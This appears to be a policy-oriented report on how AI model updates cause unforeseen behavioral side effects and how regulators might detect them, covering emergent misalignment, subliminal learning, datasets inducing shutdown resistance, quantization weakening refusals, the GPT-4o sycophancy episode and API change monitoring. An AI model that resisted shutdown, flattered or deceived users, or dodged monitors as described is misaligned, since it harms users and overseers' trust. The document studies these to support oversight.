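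| Llama-3.3 | 70 | 0.306 | −11 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 0.236 | −27 |
| Gemma-3 | 12 | 0.220 | −14 |
| Gemma-3 | 4 | 0.217 | −17 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 0.197 | −13 |
| Gemma-4 | 31 | 0.079 | −1 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 | 0.001 | 0 |

The same training had a large effect on one model and almost none on another, and size does not explain the difference. Part of it may come from the training method, LoRA, a common technique that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on to them. In Qwen3.8, the add-on did not cover much of the model's unusual architecture. Ministral-3 also lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so part of its shift may reflect reduced competence rather than increased malice. Still, a regulator that put "fine-tuning on incorrect financial advice" in one class for every model would probably get the class wrong for some models.

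For 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers also trained another copy of each model on the same requests with good answers. Those copies showed almost no shift, so the bad answers caused the problem, not fine-tuning itself.

A brief test could easily miss the damage from fine-tuning. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18.

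Harmless training data are a better test of whether a description of an update is enough for a reviewer to foresee its effects, because a sensible reviewer might worry about insecure code or bad advice whatever side effects the company expected. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model on aesthetic preferences and another on scatological ones. Of the models' coherent answers, 5.9 and 4.5 percent respectively were misaligned, compared with about 4 percent in another team's experiment with misaligned code. These rates are low and depend on a single judge model, but a reviewer told only that a model was "trained on aesthetic preferences" would have no reason to look for misaligned answers.

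### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can acquire a trait from data that do not appear to contain it, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They keep only the responses made up entirely of numbers and separators, then fine-tune a "student" model on them without the instruction about cats. When the researchers ask the student for its favorite animal, it sometimes names cats far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

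Cloud and colleagues did not observe the effect when the teacher and student had different base models. A number list therefore seems to pass the preference only to a model that started from the same or nearly the same weights. A company could meet this condition by training a new version of its model on text that an earlier version wrote.

The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the LoRA add-on. A preference for cats passed to the student best with a small add-on, and a preference for eagles with one eight times larger. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. They used the default system prompt while training a student on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves. The student then mentioned wolves in about 50 percent of its answers with that prompt and about 13 percent with no system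 prompt, not far above the untrained model's 9 percent.

That result matters for companies that update the layers of a product separately. A tester who used one system prompt might find nothing wrong with the new weights, but a side effect of the training could appear when the company later changed the prompt. Under a scheme that classified the two updates separately, anyone who noticed the effect would attribute it to the prompt change.

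### Harmless training and rounded weights

Fine-tuning a model for an innocent purpose, such as answering questions about a company's products, can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, even though earlier safety training taught it to. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews earlier work in which this happened even with ordinary examples from standard training sets. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on about 100 harmless examples could severely weaken refusals while only mildly reducing general usefulness. Training on a few safety examples restored the refusals, which suggests that the model still represented the danger internally but no longer acted on it.

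An update can also change behavior without any training. To run a model on a phone or laptop, developers often round each weight to one of 16 values, which shrinks the model to about a quarter of its size. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which rounding weakened refusals in some cases and strengthened them in others. Developers who treat rounding only as compression, and check only whether the smaller copy is still capable, could miss these changes.

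*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small models with copies rounded to 4-bit precision. One copy was more likely than its original to continue a harmful reply that the test had started. Another complied with 34.8 percent of prompts designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 45.0 percent for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognizing danger. The third copy showed no significant change.

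To test whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect, Kaya shuffled the rounding errors among the weights. The shuffled errors moved behavior in either direction, and their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the effect, and halving them roughly halved it. So the effect depended on the specific errors the rounding made. Two rounding methods with the same number of bits per weight could have different effects on the same model.

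The experiments on insecure code, number lists and rounding all support the claim about plain descriptions. In each, a true description, as detailed as many entries in a drug company's annual report, could fit updates that behave quite differently. The experiments do not show how often this happens, because researchers look for surprising effects and publish the ones they find. A more detailed description might also distinguish the updates better. "Insecure code written for a security course" would have distinguished Betley's control from the harmful version, but only a reviewer who already knew that the framing mattered would have thought to ask for that detail.

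### Predicting effects from the training data

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested whether reading training data is enough to predict its effect on a model. They built an automated search for datasets that look ordinary but produce an unexpected behavior, such as resisting shutdown or recommending drunk driving. The search proposed datasets of about 150 requests and answers, fine-tuned a small model on each, and tested the result. It favored datasets that changed the model's behavior, resembled normal training data, and had effects that language models predicted incorrectly. The researchers rechecked the candidates with stronger judge models and kept 6,575.

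One of them contains everyday questions with ordinary answers. A model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated, distressed apologies.

The researchers then asked machine learning specialists to read a sample of 64 datasets and predict one behavior, from a list of eight, that each dataset would produce. The 21 specialists included in the analysis were right 63 percent of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time, because many datasets produced several of the behaviors. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86 percent of the time.

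However, the model's score overstates its skill. Resisting shutdown was a side effect of 67 percent of the datasets, and the model often chose that answer. Someone who always gave that answer without reading anything would have scored higher than the specialists. When only the behavior the search had targeted counted as correct, the specialists scored 21 percent and the model 57 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing.

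These figures come from data that the researchers selected partly because it was hard to judge, so reviewers should do better on ordinary data. The effects were also often modest, and some did not recur when the researchers trained the model again. But most were not specific to one small model. When the researchers trained five other models on the datasets, 72 percent of the datasets had a measurable effect in all five. Among the datasets that every automated reader had misjudged, 53 percent did.

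#### Forecasting with past results

A reviewer can do better by combining the data with a record of earlier training runs. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 5,000 questions of the form "Will training this model on this dataset make it significantly more deceptive?" The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehavior. To mimic judging a new product, the researchers tested their forecasts on the five most capable models and on datasets not used to build the forecaster.

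Their method has four steps:

1. A language model samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and reports any corrupting patterns.
2. Another reading scores how coherently the data push toward the behavior in question.
3. The highest such score for any behavior measures how strongly the data push toward misbehavior in general.
4. A statistical formula, fitted to earlier training runs, combines these scores with how often the behavior emerged in those runs and how often the model showed it before training.

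The table compares this method with simpler ones. The score is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a random case where the behavior emerged than to a random case where it did not, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| The model predicting its own behavior after training | 0.45 |
| Leading models that simply read examples and answer | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model trained on earlier outcomes | 0.68 |
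| A leading model given the four measurements | 0.79 |
| The four measurements combined by the fitted formula | 0.80 |

On a test set in which the behavior emerged in half the cases, the best forecaster was right about 70 percent of the time. That refutes the strong claim that training data reveal nothing about side effects, but that accuracy is less useful for deciding which updates need review. In the original test set, the behavior emerged in about 22 percent of cases. If the forecaster were right 70 percent of the time about both harmful and harmless cases, then out of 100 cases from that set it would correctly flag about 15 harmful ones, miss about 7, and wrongly flag about 23 harmless ones. An agency could use such forecasts to decide which updates to examine first, but not to exempt updates from testing.

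The formula relies almost entirely on the measure of general misbehavior, so the forecaster predicts whether something will go wrong better than it predicts what will go wrong. Knowing whether something will go wrong might be enough to choose a class for the change. But a company also has to know which properties to retest, which requires an equivalent of the FAA's affected area.

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a real training set. This reduced misbehavior on their multiple-choice tests in most cases. In long simulated conversations, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

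### Persona vectors

A developer can also measure how a model processes the training data internally. As a model handles text, it calculates long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. In 2025, a team led by Runjin Chen, separate from the forecasting group, proposed using them to track character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how developers obtain a "persona vector" for a trait from nothing more than a description in words. The procedure, including its use on training data, is roughly this:

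1. The developer describes a trait, such as sycophancy.
2. A language model turns the description into instructions that encourage the trait, instructions that discourage it, and questions likely to bring it out.
3. The model under study answers the questions under both sets of instructions.
4. The developer averages the activations for each set of answers and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is the persona vector, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the trait.
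5. To score a training set, the developer measures how far its answers lie in that direction compared with the answers the model would have given by itself. A large gap is a warning that training will strengthen the trait.

There is good evidence that such directions exist before fine-tuning and affect its results. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions taken from early in a model's first training stage could still steer the finished assistant. Nadaf found a small group of directions, shared across four unrelated subjects, that separated reckless speakers from cautious ones. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding Nadaf's directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned on bad data produced up to 45.4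 percent misaligned answers.

Emergent misalignment may therefore occur because the model already has an internal representation of a reckless character, which narrow training on bad answers strengthens in all contexts. If that is right, the side effects are less arbitrary than they look, and a developer who knows where to measure could predict some of them. However, Nadaf studied only one model, and blocking the directions also removed the narrow behavior that the training taught.

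Predictions from activations have been right about the direction of a behavior change more often than about its size. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) average a model's activations over the proposed training data and add the result to the untrained model to see how its behavior changes. In a test involving a hidden preference for pandas, the method predicted a rate of 23 percent, and the rate after training was 63 percent. Searches of the data for keywords or related meanings predicted no change. On another model, the prediction took about seven and a half minutes of computing, compared with 42 minutes for the actual training. For a fine-tuning job that small, a cautious developer could train the model and test it instead.

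Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations before fine-tuning can also help predict which test questions it will answer worse afterward.

Persona vectors cover only traits that somebody thought to describe, a limit they share with the routine heparin tests. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure failed to extract some traits, although one of the missing directions could be borrowed from a related model. It is still unclear whether a set of vectors remains valid after fine-tuning, which is a problem for a company that wants to use the same vectors to check a series of updates.

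Developers can also add a persona vector to the activations during training to stop the model from learning the corresponding trait. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found that this only partly suppressed the unwanted traits and also changed how the models handled harmful requests. Most changes improved safety, but the result was less favorable in one Llama model trained on sycophantic answers.

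### Comparing the model before and after training

After training, but before release, a reviewer with full access can compare the old and new models internally. Researchers call this model diffing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed a fairly simple version of it:

1. They give both models the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text, unrelated to the fine-tuning.
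2. They record the activations in the middle of each model for the first five pieces of text in each sample.
3. They subtract the old model's activations from the new model's and average the differences.
4. They translate the average difference into the words it most strongly suggests. They also add an enlarged copy of it to the new model's activations as it writes, which exaggerates whatever the training changed.
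5. A language model studies the results and guesses the purpose of the fine-tuning.

The words for a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice included "stocks", "investments" and "high". When the researchers exaggerated the difference, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with investment tips.

The method was tested on 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. Given the internal differences and up to five test questions, the language model identified the broad purpose of the training in 91 percent of cases. Without the differences, it did so in only 39 percent, even with 50 questions. It got most of the details right in 30 percent of cases with the differences and 1 percent without them.

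Most of this success was in identifying what the model had been trained on, which its developers already knew. Recognizing that a model's training involved financial advice does not amount to predicting that it will recommend violence. In three of the six models with emergent misalignment, the internal differences alone revealed bad training data or abnormal behavior. Model diffing may therefore be more useful for checking whether a company has described a change honestly than for predicting the change's effects. A regulator with access to both versions of a model would have some chance of finding undeclared training, the equivalent of the undeclared change to heparin.

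That chance falls when the training is less narrow. When Minder and colleagues mixed the special training data with an equal amount of ordinary text, the language model could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training. In two of the three models they tested, mixing weakened the traces, but the models still largely learned the false facts. The broad training that turns a base model into an assistant left few or no readable traces.

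More elaborate methods look for individual features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to recognizable concepts. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for both models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a feature that is much stronger in one model points to something that training changed. But some apparent differences come from the dictionary itself. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an artificial test in which researchers knew which features the models shared. An apparent difference between the models showed up with a small dictionary and vanished in a setup with a larger dictionary and fewer features to find. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing crosscoders are also not sensitive enough for subtle fine-tuning, and introduces a version that aims to correct this.

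*Diff Mining* (2026) uses less computation and looks for words that the new model is more likely to produce than the old one. When researchers had fine-tuned a model on two subjects, the method could separate them.

It is unclear how much inspecting a model's internals adds to a good comparison of outputs. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the two versions' answers and describe how they differed. This performed about as well as a method that extracted features from activations, and its descriptions were usually more general.

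Researchers can know exactly what changed in a model and still not know the effects. In the rounding experiments, Kaya knew the exact error in every weight. The errors pushed activations along a direction that controls refusals, but this also happened in copies whose behavior had not changed, so the push did not by itself explain the changes in behavior. Nadaf measured how directly different weight changes pointed toward misaligned answers. A first step of training on harmless conversation pointed toward them more directly than the full changes in three models that had become misaligned.

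Comparing a model before and after narrow training can often reveal the subject of that training. But nobody has yet shown that an inspector can list the behavioral effects of a broad update from its weights alone, so anyone who has both models still has to test them to find those effects.

### From laboratory experiments to commercial updates

Most of these experiments changed a model in a way a commercial developer would avoid. The datasets for the surprising side effects had about 150 examples each, the datasets for the forecasts had 1,000 each, and Betley's had 6,000. Each dataset usually taught one thing, whereas a company training a new version combines many kinds of data, includes examples of safe behavior, and tests the result before release. Many of the experiments also used small open models and LoRA. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so another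 run might have given different results.

Mixed training could weaken side effects, because good examples may counteract bad ones. It could also make them harder to trace, as the fading differences in Minder's experiments suggest. But more varied data does not always weaken side effects. When Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects instead of one, the model became more broadly misaligned, perhaps because the bad answers then had less in common apart from their recklessness.

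Experiments cannot yet show how these tendencies balance out in commercial training, but some commercial updates have gone wrong, including the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Anthropic described another case in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026. The previous version, Opus 4.7, had been trained in business skills and in dealing with hostile AI agents. Anthropic later discovered that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior, including dishonesty. It did not publish a measurement of how much the training contributed. The connection may seem obvious in hindsight, because a negotiator can gain by concealing things, but Anthropic released the model even though it knew the training data and had full access to the weights.

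Anthropic removed that training from Opus 4.8. In a simulated retail business run by an outside testing company, the new version did not repeat the misbehavior, but it was less successful because scammers fooled it more easily and it negotiated worse deals. That effect, at least, was easy to predict from a description of the change.

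## Observations of deployed models that changed without notice

OpenAI changed the default model in ChatGPT 11 times between mid-November 2025 and the end of October 2026, about once a month. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list ten of the changes. The last appears in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies OpenAI's separate notes about its models.

| Date | Change | New model name? |
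|---|---|---|
| December 11 | GPT-5.2 replaces GPT-5.1 | Yes |
| January 22 | A new system prompt makes GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational | No |
| February 10 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more measured and puts important information first | No |
| March 3 | GPT-5.3 Instant replaces GPT-5.2 Instant | Yes |
| March 16 | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" | No |
| May 5 | GPT-5.5 Instant replaces GPT-5.3 Instant | Yes |
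| May 28 | GPT-5.5 Instant gives fewer long or bullet-heavy answers | No |
| June 24 | GPT-5.5 Instant follows complex instructions more reliably | No |
| August 6 | GPT-5.6 Luna becomes the default on the free and cheapest plans; other subscribers get a revised GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, for free users |
| October 7 | GPT-6 replaces GPT-5.6 | Yes |
| October 29 | GPT-6 becomes more concise and less flattering on the free and cheapest plans | No |

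OpenAI announced all 11 changes, but six of them kept the old model name. Six of the ten intervals between changes were shorter than 30 days, and the shortest was 13 days. If OpenAI had needed to give a regulator 30 days' notice of each change, as drug companies do for many moderate changes, it would often have had to file one update before releasing the previous one.

The table undercounts changes because it covers only the default model. In April, OpenAI also began giving ready-made answers to some common factual questions. When people use up their allowance of the main model, ChatGPT switches them to a smaller one that does not appear in its menu. OpenAI replaced that smaller model in April and again in July.

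OpenAI made at least two further changes without announcing them at the time. On January 10, 2026, it reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking, a version that reasons before answering, spent on questions at two of its settings. The same update accidentally reduced thinking time at the "Extended" setting, which people choose when they want more careful answers. OpenAI cut one of the settings again on February 3. It disclosed all of this on February 4, when it restored the Extended setting after 25 days. It also said that it adjusts thinking times periodically, so it may have made other changes without disclosing them.

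Dated snapshots seem steadier. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) detected no change between June and December 2025 in a snapshot of GPT-4o dated August 2024. When a general name always refers to the newest version, the model behind it changes with each update. OpenAI offered the February update to developers under such a name, "gpt-5.2-chat-latest", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026).

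### What release notes leave out

People who want to follow these changes have to read more than one release notes page. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI had changed ChatGPT's default model nine times in the period covered by the table. Four of those changes were missing from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, including the launches of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 Instant. The October 29 update was in the model notes but missing from the ChatGPT notes a day later.

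The entries can also be vague. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it joked about "bug fixes and performance improvements" and said that users tended to prefer the new version. OpenAI wrote that it would have liked to explain exactly how the answers differed, but that measuring and describing such differences was still a research problem. This is a problem for any scheme that classifies updates by their descriptions, because the company may not have an adequate one to submit.

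### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI did not proactively announce the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, but it posted a short release note on April 25. In the note, OpenAI said it had improved how GPT-4o saved memories and solved science and math problems, and had made subtle changes to make it more proactive in conversation. OpenAI did not mention that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

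In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it believed the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' ratings probably made the shift worse, because they can favor agreeable answers. In some cases the model's memory of past conversations also added to the flattery, though OpenAI had no evidence that this was a general effect.

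The new version did more than pay compliments. It endorsed users' doubts, fueled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI had checked it in several ways before release:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
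| User trial | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Open-ended conversations with the model | Some felt that its behavior was slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems. Some of the expert testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable numbers than to a few people's unease.

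The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn. A version that flattered people could be expected to do well. A larger trial with the same measurements might have made the company more confident without revealing the flattery.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

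The company promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a model's release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

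OpenAI has kept the last promise inconsistently. When it upgraded ChatGPT's voice feature in June 2025, it warned that users might hear unexpected changes in pitch or sounds resembling advertisements. But the first table includes six updates that kept the old model name, and OpenAI's notes for those describe improvements and no known limitations in the model's behavior. OpenAI also took more than three weeks to announce the January 2026 cuts to thinking time.

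### Faults in software, settings and prompts

Claude, Anthropic's model, gave some users worse answers in August and early September 2025 because of faults in the software and hardware that ran it. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three independent faults. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

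*Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's dates for faults whose effects overlapped. One fault affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and became more common from August 29. Another affected Sonnet 4 and a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) records that the company, while investigating, found the second fault had also affected an older model, Opus 3. At the peak, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests were affected.

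Users noticed the problems before Anthropic understood them. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), users' reports at first looked like normal variation in performance. Because a model's answers vary anyway, it can get somewhat worse without any single answer proving it. In a passage of its own account that Willison reproduced, Anthropic also said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, which users could not easily check.

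A similar episode followed in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three changes to the product, none of which altered the model's weights or the interface that other developers use:

- **Less reasoning.** On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because the tool could appear frozen while the model thought for a long time.
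- **Lost reasoning.** From March 26, a bug made the model repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning during a session. LeadDev reports that this made the model seem forgetful and used up customers' allowances faster than they expected. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.
- **Shorter messages.** On April 16, Anthropic told the model in its system prompt to write no more than 25 words between uses of its tools. Together with other prompt changes, this made its programming worse, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days later.

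The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it did not reproduce the problems in its tests or in its employees' own use of the tool.

Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot, Grok, ran with a modified system prompt on the social network X, where it answers people publicly. In February, the prompt told Grok to ignore sources that accused Donald Trump or Elon Musk, who controls xAI, of spreading misinformation. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed both incidents on rogue employees. In July, Grok praised Hitler, and xAI blamed an update that had left outdated instructions active for 16 hours.

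If xAI's explanation of the first two incidents is right, a classification scheme would not have prevented them, because the employees bypassed the company's procedures. Both incidents resemble the heparin case, in which the people who altered the product never declared the change.

Of these incidents, only the GPT-4o update clearly involved new training. The others came from changes to settings, prompts and serving software. A scheme that required approval only for retraining would have missed nearly all of them. Extending it to every part of the system would cover them, but also many more changes, most of them presumably harmless.

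### Early attempts to measure changes from outside

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and published the results in a widely discussed paper, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In their first draft, the model's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6 percent to 2.4 percent, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

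The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the study had mistaken changed behavior for lost ability. Every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the test mostly measured which answer each version favored. The June version's programs had failed because it added formatting marks around its code, which the automatic check treated as errors.

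Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added numbers that were not prime. On this expanded test, the June version's accuracy was 51 percent, down from 84 percent, partly because it was less willing to work through a problem step by step when asked. The critics were right that the first results did not show a loss of ability. But a customer whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically could still have found that it stopped working in June because of the formatting marks, even if the model could still write good code.

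The study was also weak evidence of silent updates because, as Chauvin and colleagues point out, it compared two explicitly different versions. To detect a silent update, somebody has to keep testing a model that is supposed to stay the same, and this was expensive. One earlier project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Tracking probabilities

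Before a language model chooses its next token, a short piece of text, it gives every possible token a probability. Some companies let developers see the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These numbers can reveal a small change in the model even when it still writes the same words. The method that Chauvin and colleagues developed has four steps:

1. Send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply.
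2. Record the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Repeat this many times, because the values fluctuate slightly even when nobody has changed the model.
3. Average each token's values in an earlier batch of replies and in a later batch, and calculate how far apart the averages are.
4. Shuffle the replies between the two batches many times. If the shuffled batches rarely differ as much as the real ones did, conclude that something has changed.

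The difference in the third step is

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

where a and b are a token's average log probabilities in the earlier and later batches, and n is the number of tokens. Suppose three tokens average −0.2, −2.1 and −3.0 in the earlier batch and −0.3, −1.8 and −3.2 in the later one. The differences are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, so S is 0.2. Whether this is a sign of a change depends on how much the values normally fluctuate, and the shuffling provides an estimate of that.

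One request an hour costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Comparing longer replies would cost $146 a year, and repeating a 100-question algebra test would cost $332.

Tracking probabilities was the cheap method and also the most sensitive. The researchers made 290 altered copies of five fairly small open models and measured how small a change each method could reliably detect. Tracking probabilities detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one conversation, and the removal of about 0.1 percent of a model's weights. The algebra test detected a change only when about 6 percent of the weights were removed, and the comparison of longer replies only when half were. All three methods were worse at detecting fine-tuning with LoRA, which changed the models much less.

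The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints, each a model as offered by a particular company, for more than four months. They had no independent record of real changes, so they reported only large, abrupt shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks, which hosts other developers' models, to 0.4 at xAI.

They found none at OpenAI, although they followed 19 of its endpoints for a combined 6.9 years. They would have expected about six at the average rate. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI kept the models behind those endpoints stable.

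Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 involved open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company hosting such a model can still change how it runs, for example by rounding the weights to save money or replacing the software that runs them. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

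### Looking for near ties

Most companies do not provide log probabilities, which were available for only 23 percent of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues therefore developed a second method that needs only the model's replies (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026).

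It uses the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens. At a very low temperature, a model almost always chooses the token with the highest internal score. But for a few inputs, which the researchers call "border inputs", two tokens have nearly equal scores and the model alternates between them. Even a tiny change in the model can alter how often it chooses each one.

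If only two tokens are in contention, the probability of choosing the first one is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where d is the first token's lead over the second and T is the temperature. Suppose the first token leads by 0.01, and an update puts it behind by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability falls from 50.25 to 49.75 percent, and a tester would need a huge number of replies to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, the same update lowers it from 73 to 27 percent, which a tester could detect with a few dozen replies. Inputs with a clear winner have the opposite problem at low temperatures, because a small change leaves the model's choice the same.

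To find border inputs, the researchers send random short inputs three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. Finding them took fewer than 1,500 requests for most commercial models. The researchers then resend these inputs later and compare the answers. In their experiments, this method detected small changes about as well as methods that use log probabilities, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only replies. They also tried it on 131 endpoints from 34 companies.

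This method also found undisclosed changes and a disclosed one that customers could easily have missed. Chauvin reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that the hosting company Together AI began redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a different model with twice as many weights. The company had announced this publicly, but a developer who missed the announcement would have kept requesting the old model by name and receiving answers from the new one.

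### What an alarm can and cannot show

Neither method shows whether a change matters. Both are designed to detect almost any change, including new graphics chips or a software upgrade that no user would notice. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the tokens looked different but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the company had made a superficial change to the software that converts numbers into text. A single step of fine-tuning on an ordinary conversation can also trigger an alert, although it is unlikely to affect anyone.

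Both methods could also miss a harmful change. They check only the first token of a reply, so they might not detect a change that makes answers shorter. They also test the interface that developers use. Anthropic's 2026 faults were in Claude Code and did not affect that interface, so monitoring it hourly would not have detected them. OpenAI's April 2025 update went to ChatGPT users, and testing an older dated snapshot would have missed it too.

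Companies could also make the monitoring harder. A company might recognize the test requests and answer them with the old model, though customers could discover the deception in other ways. In September 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests made through OpenRouter if they asked its GPT-4.1 models for fewer than 16 tokens. This made the one-token test impossible there, though OpenAI still allowed such requests on its own interface.

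The methods are more useful for checking whether companies disclose their changes. A regulator could monitor a model with a few questions and ask the company to explain any unreported shift. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the regulator could order a fuller comparison of the old and new versions, which requires asking many more questions and deciding which differences matter. Drug regulators had no similar routine check to alert them to the contaminated heparin.

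### Whether quick rollback can replace prior approval

A company can restore an earlier version of a model for all its users in about a day, much faster than drug companies and aircraft manufacturers can recall their products. This is a reason to let AI companies release updates without waiting for approval, as long as they watch for problems and reverse any update that goes wrong.

Experience gives the argument some support. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it. The company had wanted to improve the length of the model's answers, but its automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags, so users did not have to work out what was wrong.

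Prior approval probably would not have stopped the GPT-4o update either. A regulator would have seen the same good test results and satisfied users. It might have taken the expert testers' unease more seriously than OpenAI did, but it would have had little hard evidence for a refusal.

However, a rollback can begin only after somebody notices the problem, and this has often taken much longer than the rollback itself.

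| Fault | Time until the company fixed it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: limit on message length | 4 days | User complaints |
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | About 5 days | User feedback and internal monitoring |
| o4-mini: more content flags | Less than a week | Automated monitoring |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4: degraded answers | 10 days | User reports |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 15 days | User complaints |
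| GPT-5.2 Thinking: accidental cut to thinking time | 25 days | OpenAI did not say |
| Claude Sonnet 4: degraded answers | 30 days | User reports |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | Up to 47 days | User complaints |

The list includes only faults that companies found and chose to disclose, so it may omit some that lasted longer. Faults that affected a few requests, or made answers only slightly worse, tended to last longer than obvious ones.

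Some harms also cannot be undone. Restoring the old GPT-4o did not help anyone who had already acted on the updated version's encouragement. People had read Grok's public posts before xAI could remove them. OpenAI did not estimate in either of its accounts how many people its update had harmed, so the extent of the damage over those five days is unknown.

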